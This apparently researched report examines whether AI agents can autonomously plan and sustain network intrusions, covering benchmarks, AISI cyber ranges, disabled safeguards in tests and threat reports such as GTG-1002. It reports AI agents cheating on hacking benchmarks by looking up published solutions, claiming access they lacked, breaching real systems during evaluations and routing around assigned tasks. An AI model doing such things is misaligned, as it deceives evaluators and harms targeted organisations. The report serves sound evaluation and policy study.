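# Can current AI models sustain and adapt a network intrusion without human help? What the public evidence shows

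## What an intrusion campaign demands and how AI agents are tested on it

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually to copy documents, divert money or disrupt operations. Some intrusions are over in minutes, but an intrusion campaign often lasts days or weeks. It is a connected series of actions against a network, from first access to a final goal, in which the attacker has to plan, get round obstacles and keep going. Until recently, people made practically all the decisions in a campaign. AI models can now operate computers for hours at a time, and evaluators in government and industry have begun to test whether a model can run a whole campaign without human help.

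Threat analysts use the word "campaign" a little more widely. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour. According to *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, a campaign in MITRE's usage can include several victims, linked by common objectives, infrastructure or methods. The security training institute SANS concedes that there is no objective threshold for when linked intrusions become a campaign. Tests of AI models are narrower than either usage, because each test has one network, one goal and a fixed end.

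### The stages of an intrusion

Specialists divide an intrusion into stages and differ mainly over how many. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses four in *Common cyber attacks* (2016). The attacker looks for weaknesses in the target (survey), gets into a position to exploit one (delivery), exploits it to gain some unauthorised access (breach), and then acts inside the system to achieve their goal (affect). *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adapts a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin for testing AI. MITRE lists fifteen attacker goals, from reconnaissance to impact. Two of them, stealth and the impairment of defences, matter only when people or software are monitoring the network, so a test on an unmonitored network reveals little about either.

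Much of what makes a campaign long falls within the NCSC's last stage. A breach often gives the attacker only a foothold, a first point of access inside the network, on a machine of little interest in itself. From there the attacker explores, collects passwords and permissions, spreads to other machines and may set up a lasting way back in. The NCSC notes that a persistent attacker repeats the stages, probing for whatever leads closer to the goal. A determined attacker who stays undetected carries on until they reach it.

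A campaign is therefore more than a sum of exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of particular flaws. Suppose an attack needs thirty steps in a row, and the attacker has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the attacker can't recover from an error, the whole attack succeeds about 21% of the time. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same odds, it succeeds about 93% of the time. The whole difference comes from recovery, since the attacker's skill at each step is the same in both cases. This calculation is idealised, because a failed step on a real network may alert a defender and spoil the second try. Defenders also place controls at several stages, so an attacker with a wholly new exploit can still fail at another stage, according to The CyberWire, a security news outlet. It adds that an attacker who runs into one control will look for a way round it.

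### Four abilities and how to observe them

Whether a model can run a campaign unaided depends on four abilities: planning, adapting, sustaining effort and working without human help. A model can have some of these and lack others. For example, an agent might plan well but give up early, or work for days without coming up with any ideas.

Planning means choosing and ordering intermediate steps that lead to a distant goal. To observe it, evaluators give the agent a goal but no route, then check whether the targets it picks serve the goal or are just easy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this on a simulated network called Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only an objective. Evidence of planning is weaker when the designers have laid a path through the network, because an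 agent can get far by taking whichever opening comes next.

An agent adapts when it changes course after an action fails, is detected or is blocked. Repeating the same action with small variations does not count. Evaluators can test adaptation by cancelling a password the agent has obtained, or cutting off the machine through which it came in, and seeing whether it notices the loss and takes another route. Some actions fail in every test, but detection and blocking require an active defender, meaning a person or system that watches the network and responds during the attack. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) says existing benchmarks largely measure what a model knows, and do not adequately measure how far it can get through a real intrusion while adapting to what it discovers.

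Staying power is the ability to keep pursuing a goal over a long run. The test is whether, late in the run, the agent is still making progress or has started repeating itself, losing track of what it found earlier, or declaring the job finished when it is not. AISI tracked progress in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by plotting the number of attack steps completed against the amount of text the model had processed.

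Security specialists already use the word "persistence" to mean retained access, which is different from staying power. MITRE's *Persistence* entry defines it as keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. A small program that reopens a connection whenever a computer restarts provides retained access without having any staying power. An agent that loses its access after an hour and works for two days to regain it has staying power, even though it has no access during those two days.

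Working without human help is, on paper, the simplest of the four to check. An evaluator counts the human decisions between the starting instruction and the end of the run, such as picking a target, correcting a mistake, approving a step or confirming a result. The run is autonomous if the count is zero. The evaluator also needs to check the starting instruction, because a person who writes a detailed attack plan into it has made those decisions in advance. OpenAI's definition of "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, covers both points. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A model that falls short of this may still be very useful to a skilled attacker, but measuring that requires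 separate tests.

### What evaluators are testing

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. Evaluators test a larger system that includes the model. To see its parts, suppose a small museum wants a model to correct the dates in its catalogue of 5,000 objects.

The museum's technician runs the model in a loop with tools, so that it opens a record, reads it, makes a correction, checks the result and moves on to the next. A model run this way is called an agent. The software around it, which supplies the connection to the catalogue, a file for notes and standing instructions, is called the scaffold. The technician also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may read and write in one attempt (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). An agent that runs out of budget at record 3,000 has failed, but perhaps only because of the limit.

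The technician notices that the agent keeps losing its place, gives it a better search tool, rewrites the instructions and tries again. This is elicitation, the effort to get the best performance the model can give. The company that supplies the model may also have added safeguards. It may have trained the model to decline certain requests, such as listing the home addresses of people who gave objects to the museum, and it may run a second program that blocks such a list if the model produces one anyway.

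All these parts recur in tests of hacking ability and affect the score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold's instructions, tools and structure, which raised the success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. A score therefore depends on the model, scaffold and budget together, and a model may fail only because nobody has yet found the right set-up.

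### Three kinds of evidence

The oldest practical test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Scoring is easy because the agent either retrieves the flag or doesn't, and evaluators can run the same puzzle many times and grade puzzles by difficulty. AISI's difficulty scale runs from tasks for people with less than a year's experience to expert tasks that typically require more than ten years. Evaluators have to keep their puzzles private because a model's training data may include published solutions. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished puzzles for that reason.

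CTFs are easy to score because they are isolated tasks, but that isolation also limits what we can conclude from them. Even expert-level puzzles test specific skills one at a time, as AISI points out, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. Irregular, a firm whose tests OpenAI and Anthropic use, argues in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that single-task tests are very useful but insufficient to capture real attacks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that such tests represent defensive monitoring poorly. A hard puzzle does require some planning and changes of approach, but on a small scale. A solution always exists, and there is usually no penalty for a clumsy attempt.

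Those shortcomings led AISI to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines for practising or testing attack and defence. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes both formats and uses its ranges to test whether an agent can link the steps of a whole attack. Ranges differ in ways that affect what their results mean. AISI describes its earlier ranges as attack chains that begin at initial network access, so the search for a way in goes largely untested. Designers plant a route to the goal in some ranges, such as AISI's The Last Ones, but not in others, such as Zero Energy. Some ranges also have an active defender.

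Scoring also varies. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues for reporting which parts of an attack an agent can perform, alongside the final success rate, and has a separate track for turning a foothold into wider control of a network. Booz Allen scores how many of seven stages a model completes, once with login credentials and once without.

Companies and agencies publish threat reports on attacks they have observed. The best-known example in this field concerns a group that the AI company Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, Anthropic detected the espionage operation in mid-September 2025, found that it involved its Claude model, and attributed it to Chinese state-backed hackers. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, calls the agent in that campaign semi-autonomous.

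Reports of this sort include details that a test is unlikely to reveal. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the agent regularly claimed access it did not have, and people had to check its findings, which slowed the campaign. Such reports also show what attackers choose to use AI for. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and the examples they list are mostly single tasks, such as researching a target's infrastructure or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. They concluded that evaluators had concentrated on the exploitation of flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and maintaining access.

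Threat reports are limited by how they are produced. They cover only attacks that someone noticed, and an AI company can see what passes through its own service but not what the attackers discuss among themselves. Nobody can rerun the attack with one thing changed. Most importantly, if people made the important decisions, the model may have been unable to make them, or the attackers may have chosen not to let it.

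| Evidence | Planning | Adaptation | Staying power | Without human help | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF task | On a small scale, within one puzzle | After failed attempts | Little, as each puzzle is a single job | Yes, if nobody intervenes | Spreading through a network; the cost of getting noticed |
| Cyber range | Yes, most clearly where designers planted no route | After failures; after detection or blocking only with an active defender | Yes, up to the limit on tokens or time | Yes, as evaluators control and log every input | Real users and staff; features the designers left out |
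| Threat report | Partly, where records separate the model's choices from people's | Sometimes, and against real defenders | In outline, from the dates of events | Partly, as the publisher has to estimate the human share | Attacks nobody detected; what the model could have done alone |

### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Many of the most striking test results come from models with their safeguards disabled, because an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has to prevent it from refusing. If the museum asks for the donors' addresses and the agent refuses, the museum learns something about the product's rules but not whether the agent could have found the addresses.

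Safeguards are also a poor basis for judging ability because they vary so much. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to bypass safeguards on biological requests rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its trained-in refusals are easy to remove, and the supplier cannot restore them afterwards.

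Tests run with safeguards disabled measure a model's ability and don't predict what a member of the public will get from the product. AISI says this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its account of a test in which two OpenAI models took over the simulated network with their cyber safeguards disabled. Those safeguards are on in public use. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

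However, the refusal rate counts single requests, and a campaign consists of many, so the rate does not measure the share of campaigns stopped. A refusal at a critical moment could end an attack, but the attacker can also rephrase the request or try another model.

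## Three answers to whether current models can do it

By December 2026, people who had studied the evidence had given three answers. Analysts at Google say that attacks without human help have arrived. AISI's evaluators have shown that models can take over a network that nobody is watching, and they say they have not shown more than that. Several security researchers outside the AI companies reply that people still set up and steer real operations, so the public record does not show that a model can run a whole campaign on its own.

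### Unaided attacks have arrived

Google makes the boldest claim. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, announced in November 2026 that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The group had found a system, which it named exploit_agent, that turned newly released software fixes into attacks on computers that did not yet have them. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, with no human involved at any stage, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the case as part of a wider move from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents.

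In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst in the group, said that in May Google had seen an attacker use AI to help find a flaw and write code to exploit it. By November, it had seen language models find the flaw, write the code and use it to break in. She said that agents now explore several routes, troubleshoot their own errors and reach objectives "in seconds and minutes". Her account covers planning and adaptation, but not how long an agent can keep going.

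Somebody had to build exploit_agent, connect it to language models and switch it on, but Google considers the attacks autonomous because the system needed no approval or further instructions once it was running. If nobody has to steer each attack, the number of skilled attackers no longer limits the number of attacks. Google points to an August campaign in which attackers used language models to compile target lists and went after hundreds of organisations that were customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software.

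Government tests also support this view from outside the industry. Two OpenAI models took over AISI's Zero Energy network without human help. Peter Haigh responded in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes at length. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. It considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. It also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC is judging what models could do, so its post supports Google on capability but does not confirm that unaided campaigns are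 under way.

AISI said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The relevant criterion covers novel attacks on hardened targets.

The pace of change is another argument for Google's side. In April 2026, AISI could not say whether the best model at the time could attack a well-defended system. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, with stronger controls, and the new models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. Thesis9 adds that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign of a slowdown. The previous gap closed within months, so anyone who doubts the models because of a remaining gap has to explain why this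 one will last. That is a good reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't show whether the gap has already closed.

### Nobody has shown success against active defenders

AISI's own reports contain the best case for a narrower conclusion. In April, AISI judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone first gave it access to the network. The simulated networks in that evaluation had no active defenders and no defensive software, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

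Zero Energy removed some of these doubts because its machines had automated protection and specialists had reviewed its design. But it had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, as Zorz reports from AISI's technical account. AISI concluded that the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. The NCSC also warned against taking the result as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

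A defender matters so much because the models won by trial and error. AISI found that they treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses and running experiments to test them. On an unwatched network, a failed experiment wastes little besides time and tokens. Suppose instead that a security team has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing each action, and that noticing one is enough to end the attack. An agent that needs 200 actions would get through about 82% of the time, but one that needs 2,000 would get through only about 14% of the time. Real alerts don't arrive at random like this, and some experiments run on the attacker's own machine, where the defender can't see them. Even so, a watchful defender hinders an agent that relies on trial and error more than one that goes straight to the goal.

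Some evidence from real attacks suggests that agents are easy to notice. Otto reports that, according to Google's analysts, the tools they observed sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. The NCSC expects that defenders could probably detect attacks by the latest models too. However, a noisy agent may have had no reason to be quiet. AISI gave its models a goal and no penalty for alerts, so their conduct on Zero Energy is weak evidence of how they would behave if the task required stealth.

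The other limits AISI lists concern how much of a campaign the test covered. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, so in effect they began with a foothold. Their goal was administrative control of one part of the network, and the run ended when they got it. Zero Energy therefore tested the middle of a campaign, leaving out most of the work of getting in and everything an attacker does after taking control, such as removing documents unnoticed or keeping access for months.

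None of this means that models would fail against defenders. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more than it has shown. Attackers also don't need to beat the best-defended organisations. If the NCSC is right about the weaker British networks, attackers using a model that can take over only poorly monitored networks would still have plenty of targets.

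### People still choose, build and rescue the operations

The third answer emerged in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, in which spies had used Claude. Arash Shaghaghi, a cybersecurity lecturer at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that AI now greatly speeds up and enlarges the work of a human attacker, but he disagreed that fully autonomous attacks had suddenly arrived. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks looked basic but their orchestration was new. In AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, Jeff Sims called the attack "still gated by human reasoning in key decision boundaries", though he expected machines to take over those decisions in the near future.

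IAPS read the same disclosure very differently. It described the campaign as apparently the first public example of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets, while noting that the campaign's impact was not publicly known. Anthropic estimated that humans did as little as 10 to 20 percent of the work, according to The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025). That figure can support either reading, because the human share may have included nothing essential or every decision on which the operation depended.

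These researchers were judging the models of 2025, and Sims's forecast may since have come true. But their argument also applies to Google's case. According to *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), Google's analysts placed the threat at "Stage 5" of their scale, at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That is hard to reconcile with an attack that had no human in the loop, unless the operator only started the system and collected the results. Vanderlee's description of what the models automated also ends with unauthorised access to an organisation, which is an early step in a campaign. Investigators found scripts for later work inside a network, but it is unclear from the scripts whether a person or a model decided to run them. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked,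 as Matthews notes, although data stolen from victims was on the server.

In response to Google's report, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system could go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person directing each step. But he said that well-resourced state hackers still had an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets.

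The sceptics can also point out that much of the evidence comes from interested parties. Google published its warning alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a security product built on its own Gemini model. OpenAI rates the danger of the models it sells, and Anthropic wrote the account of an attack that used Claude. But some of what companies publish goes against their interests, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude had invented credentials. AISI and the NCSC have nothing to sell, and an AISI technical report describes the flaws in its own test. The conflict of interest is a good reason to ask companies for fuller records, but not to dismiss what they report.

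Events in the summer of 2026 are harder for the sceptics to explain. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. No criminal or spy was helping them. Most of the break-ins used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials, and fell far short of a campaign. But they show that a model can breach a real system without a skilled attacker guiding it.

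### What all three accept

Nobody in this debate attributes the present danger to new kinds of attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, says that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said almost the same when launching its annual review. He said the risk comes from weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit in bulk. The review adds, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want.

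They also agree that attackers are using the technology more. In September and early November, officials had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. A rise in attacks can also include many that fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google judged that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

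On Zero Energy, the best models did original research of a kind AISI had never seen in its ranges, yet real attackers use AI mostly to exploit old weaknesses. One likely reason is access. The NCSC says that attackers rely on cheap open models or illegal resellers, whereas AISI tested two of OpenAI's strongest models with their cyber safeguards off. Another likely reason is that original research is a waste of effort while so many computers lack ordinary updates. The best models may therefore be more capable than real attacks suggest, and most attackers may have less capable AI than AISI's tests suggest.

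### Where they part

The three answers differ on six points. One is whether scores on hacking puzzles carry over to campaigns. None of the three camps rests its whole case on these scores, but they are the most plentiful evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the "elite" grade, yet it took over Zero Energy in every completed run. A campaign may not require the hardest kinds of hacking. If so, neither failure nor success on the hardest challenges would settle whether a model can succeed on a network.

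The camps also disagree about whether results from simulated networks apply to real ones. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, real users or neglected old equipment. Thesis9 notes that a small network offers fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. Neglected equipment would probably help the attacker, while cloud services would have defences that AISI has not tested the models against.

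The set-up of the tests can also raise or lower a score. AISI's configuration error helped the models, as did its decision to turn off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation and its use of software that lacked the latest updates. But the lack of internet access held the models back, and AISI says that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve the results. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI thinks that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed that result.

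In discussing defenders, Google's analysts stress the attacker's speed, while AISI stresses the absence of a security team. Both could be right, because detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The fastest run on Zero Energy took little more than five hours, so a team that reads its alerts the next morning would have been too late. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defence would struggle to keep pace. If he is right, fast agents will often face slow human responders, and a test against a fully staffed security team would understate how well the models would do against a typical company.

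How long an agent can keep working matters more for some goals than for others. Human campaigns take weeks partly because people work slowly and sleep, so an agent that finishes the same job overnight doesn't need to last two weeks. A spy who wants to read a ministry's correspondence for a year does need an agent that lasts, however fast the break-in was. Costello's remark about long-running operations concerns this second kind of campaign, and neither exploit_agent's quick break-ins nor AISI's test, which ended once a model had control, shows whether it is correct.

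The last dispute is over how much people did, and the camps often count different things. Google counts decisions people make during a run, while the sceptics also count choosing victims, building tools and repairing failed attempts. An agent can be autonomous if people built its tools beforehand, but not if someone restarted it with a hint when it got stuck. Outsiders can seldom tell from a published summary of an attack whether that happened.

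No single experiment would settle the disagreement. If a model took over a network while a competent team defended it, AISI's main reservation would be answered, but the sceptics could still say that no real attacker had done the same. Full records of a real campaign might satisfy the sceptics but still reveal little about how a model performs against strong defences, if the victims had none. For each disputed point, the table gives one finding that should sway the doubters (AISI's evaluators or the sceptics) and one that should sway those who say that unaided attacks have arrived.

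| Disputed point | Should move the doubters | Should move those who say unaided attacks have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle scores | Scores on private puzzles predict which new models will complete a simulated network | Models with equal scores differ widely on networks |
| Range results | Models succeed as often in authorised tests on live company networks | Models that clear the ranges stall on live networks |
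| Test set-ups | Models still take over Zero Energy from outside, after AISI corrects the configuration error | Success rates collapse once AISI corrects the error |
| Defenders | Models reach the goal while a competent team responds, and find another way after losing access | An ordinary security team stops most runs |
| How long agents last | Agents still make progress after weeks, despite setbacks | Progress stops after a day or two, even with a larger budget |
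| What people did | Complete records of a real campaign contain no human decision after the start | The records show people approving key steps or rescuing failed runs |

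## What hacking puzzles and short tasks measure

Most public scores for AI hacking ability come from puzzles and other short tasks. The best models of 2026 have solved nearly everything in the older collections, so evaluators have written harder puzzles or switched to real software. Whether a high score matters for intrusion campaigns depends on what the test measures.

### How a benchmark works

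A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that different models attempt under the same conditions. Designers of capture-the-flag benchmarks take puzzles from human competitions or commission new ones. They put each puzzle in a container, a sealed software environment that starts in the same state every time. They then hide the flag inside the container and check that a solution works. Every agent gets the same instructions, tools and token budget.

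The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over several runs of each puzzle. Some evaluators instead count a puzzle as solved if any one of a dozen attempts succeeds. OpenAI has scored its professional-level puzzles that way, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. A model with a 10% chance of solving each puzzle on each try would score 10% by the usual method and about 72% with twelve tries. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can fail eleven times without consequences, but attackers can seldom safely assume that on a monitored network.

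*Cybench* (2024) rates the difficulty of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one in the original contest. The best of the eight models tested in 2024 could solve puzzles that had taken the fastest team up to 11 minutes, but without hints, no model could solve any that had taken longer. The hardest puzzle had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes.

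The top Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. In 2026 Anthropic reported scores near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

An agent may pass a public puzzle by looking up a published solution. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successes under ordinary instructions. Excluding those successes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench records, so the problem varies a lot between tests or between auditors. Cheating is unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores. On hard puzzles that Irregular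 keeps private, which have no published solutions, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn.

### AISI's expert puzzles

AISI also keeps its 95 puzzles private. It sorts them into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at that level, averaged over five runs with a budget of up to 50 million tokens.

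The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a later AISI comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the expert puzzles, down from 73%. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Neither AISI's April post nor The Decoder's article explains the drop in Mythos Preview's score.

A change of model version is one possible reason. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received after its first tests, completed The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, in 6 of 10 attempts. But the later comparison lists 3 completions in 10 for Mythos Preview, the same as in April, so AISI was probably still reporting on the original version. AISI may instead have run the puzzles again or changed which ones it counted.

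The difference between Mythos Preview's two scores, 73% and 68.6%, is small. All four scores in the comparison are consistent with 105 attempts, which would be five runs at each of 21 expert puzzles. If so, 73% is 77 successes and 68.6% is 72, and two sets of runs could easily differ by that much by chance. Which score is used does determine whether Mythos Preview ranks above GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%, but The Decoder reports that the gap between the two models was within the margin of error.

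Puzzles below the expert tier leave little room to measure further improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of practitioner puzzles, and every leading model has solved all the basic ones since at least February 2026.

### From invented flaws to real software

Competition puzzles contain invented flaws, usually in a small program. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,507 flaws that developers had found and fixed in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the program's code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt succeeds only if an automated test shows that the input crashes the old version and not the repaired one, which is good evidence that the agent found the right flaw rather than a different one. Human experts need about five hours for such a task.

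CyberGym also lets evaluators vary how much help the agent gets. At the hardest of its four levels, the agent sees only the code and must find the flaw itself. At the easiest, it also sees the repair, like an attacker who studies a software update to learn what it fixed. The best models scored about 20% on the standard level in 2025. A year later, Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague for any model to score 100%. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the approach to every stage of a flaw's life cycle, including repair.

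*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could take the much harder step from crashing a program to controlling it. It gave them 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system, along with an input that triggered each one. The agent had to turn the flaw into an exploit that ran code it had no permission to run, which was the only way to read the flag. An AI judge then read the record of the run to check that the agent had used the assigned flaw. With safeguards disabled and a two-hour limit per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. Five other models succeeded on between 4 and 54.

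Those totals exclude 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured, and 90 that GPT-5.5 captured, by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but in a few runs it concluded that the assigned flaw was a dead end and looked for another. The researchers reasonably excluded these runs so that every model would face the same problem. But a real attacker could use any flaw that worked, so the official scores are too low as a measure of attack ability. These runs are also direct evidence of adaptation, though only within one program and with nobody trying to stop the agent.

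The models also differed in how long they could keep making progress on a single problem. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable, and it solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well beyond the second hour. These tests didn't measure how either model would cope with a week of different problems.

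In the main experiment, the researchers turned off the standard protections that make flaws in modern software harder to exploit. They then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. These protections are fixed obstacles that don't detect an attack, and nobody changes them in response to one.

ExploitGym, which evaluators were also using during a testing incident in July 2026, still separates the best models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialised security model scored 48.5% in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), using OpenAI's figures, reports 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that they thought only 60 to 70% of the flaws could lead to the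 required level of control with protections off. If OpenAI used the same tasks and rules, GPT-6 Cyber has solved roughly 70 to 80% of the solvable tasks.

Models can reach the maximum score on a newer benchmark within months. ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in a browser component and gives credit for partial progress towards full control. In June 2026 Epoch AI named it as one of the tests that could still distinguish between the best models. Gooding (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% by early September. Constantin (2026) had described the same problem in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* in July, a few weeks before an American deadline for new testing standards.

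Irregular's *FrontierCyber* is an attempt to build a test that lasts longer. Its challenges contain no planted flaws, and where no answer has been published, an agent can't succeed by remembering one. The agent faces a real system, such as a phone, a database or an online service, with its normal defences in place. It gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and has to work out how to reach it. Some goals require a chain of actions, including keeping access to a phone after it restarts.

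This design also makes the results less certain. The designers have to estimate in advance whether each challenge is easy, medium, hard or elite, then correct the estimate after seeing how models perform. Human experts have to interpret some partial successes. The challenges also change as vendors fix their products and researchers publish new flaws, so Irregular warns against comparing one model's score from June with another's from September, even on the same version of the test. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges, so for now the test can still measure improvement at the highest level.

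### Measuring tasks in human time

A percentage score stops being informative once models can solve nearly every task. Evaluators therefore also estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI sets this rate at 80%.

AISI calculates a model's time horizon using the time each task takes a human. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its set and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then runs the model on all the tasks and records how often the model succeeds on each. Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, so a curve can summarise the results, with a success rate that starts high for tasks of a few minutes and falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve has dropped to 80%. For Claude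 Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

The 16 minutes are how long a person would take, and the model may take more or less time. They also aren't a limit on the length of task the model can complete. If its success rate follows the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for such data, and falls from 80% at 16 minutes to 50% at one hour, the model would still complete about one in five tasks that take people four hours. That could be useful to an attacker who can tolerate failures, but not reliable enough for one who needs every step to work.

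AISI also fits a growth trend to the best models of each period. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the newer rate, Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 94 minutes in a year, compared with about 45 minutes at the older rate.
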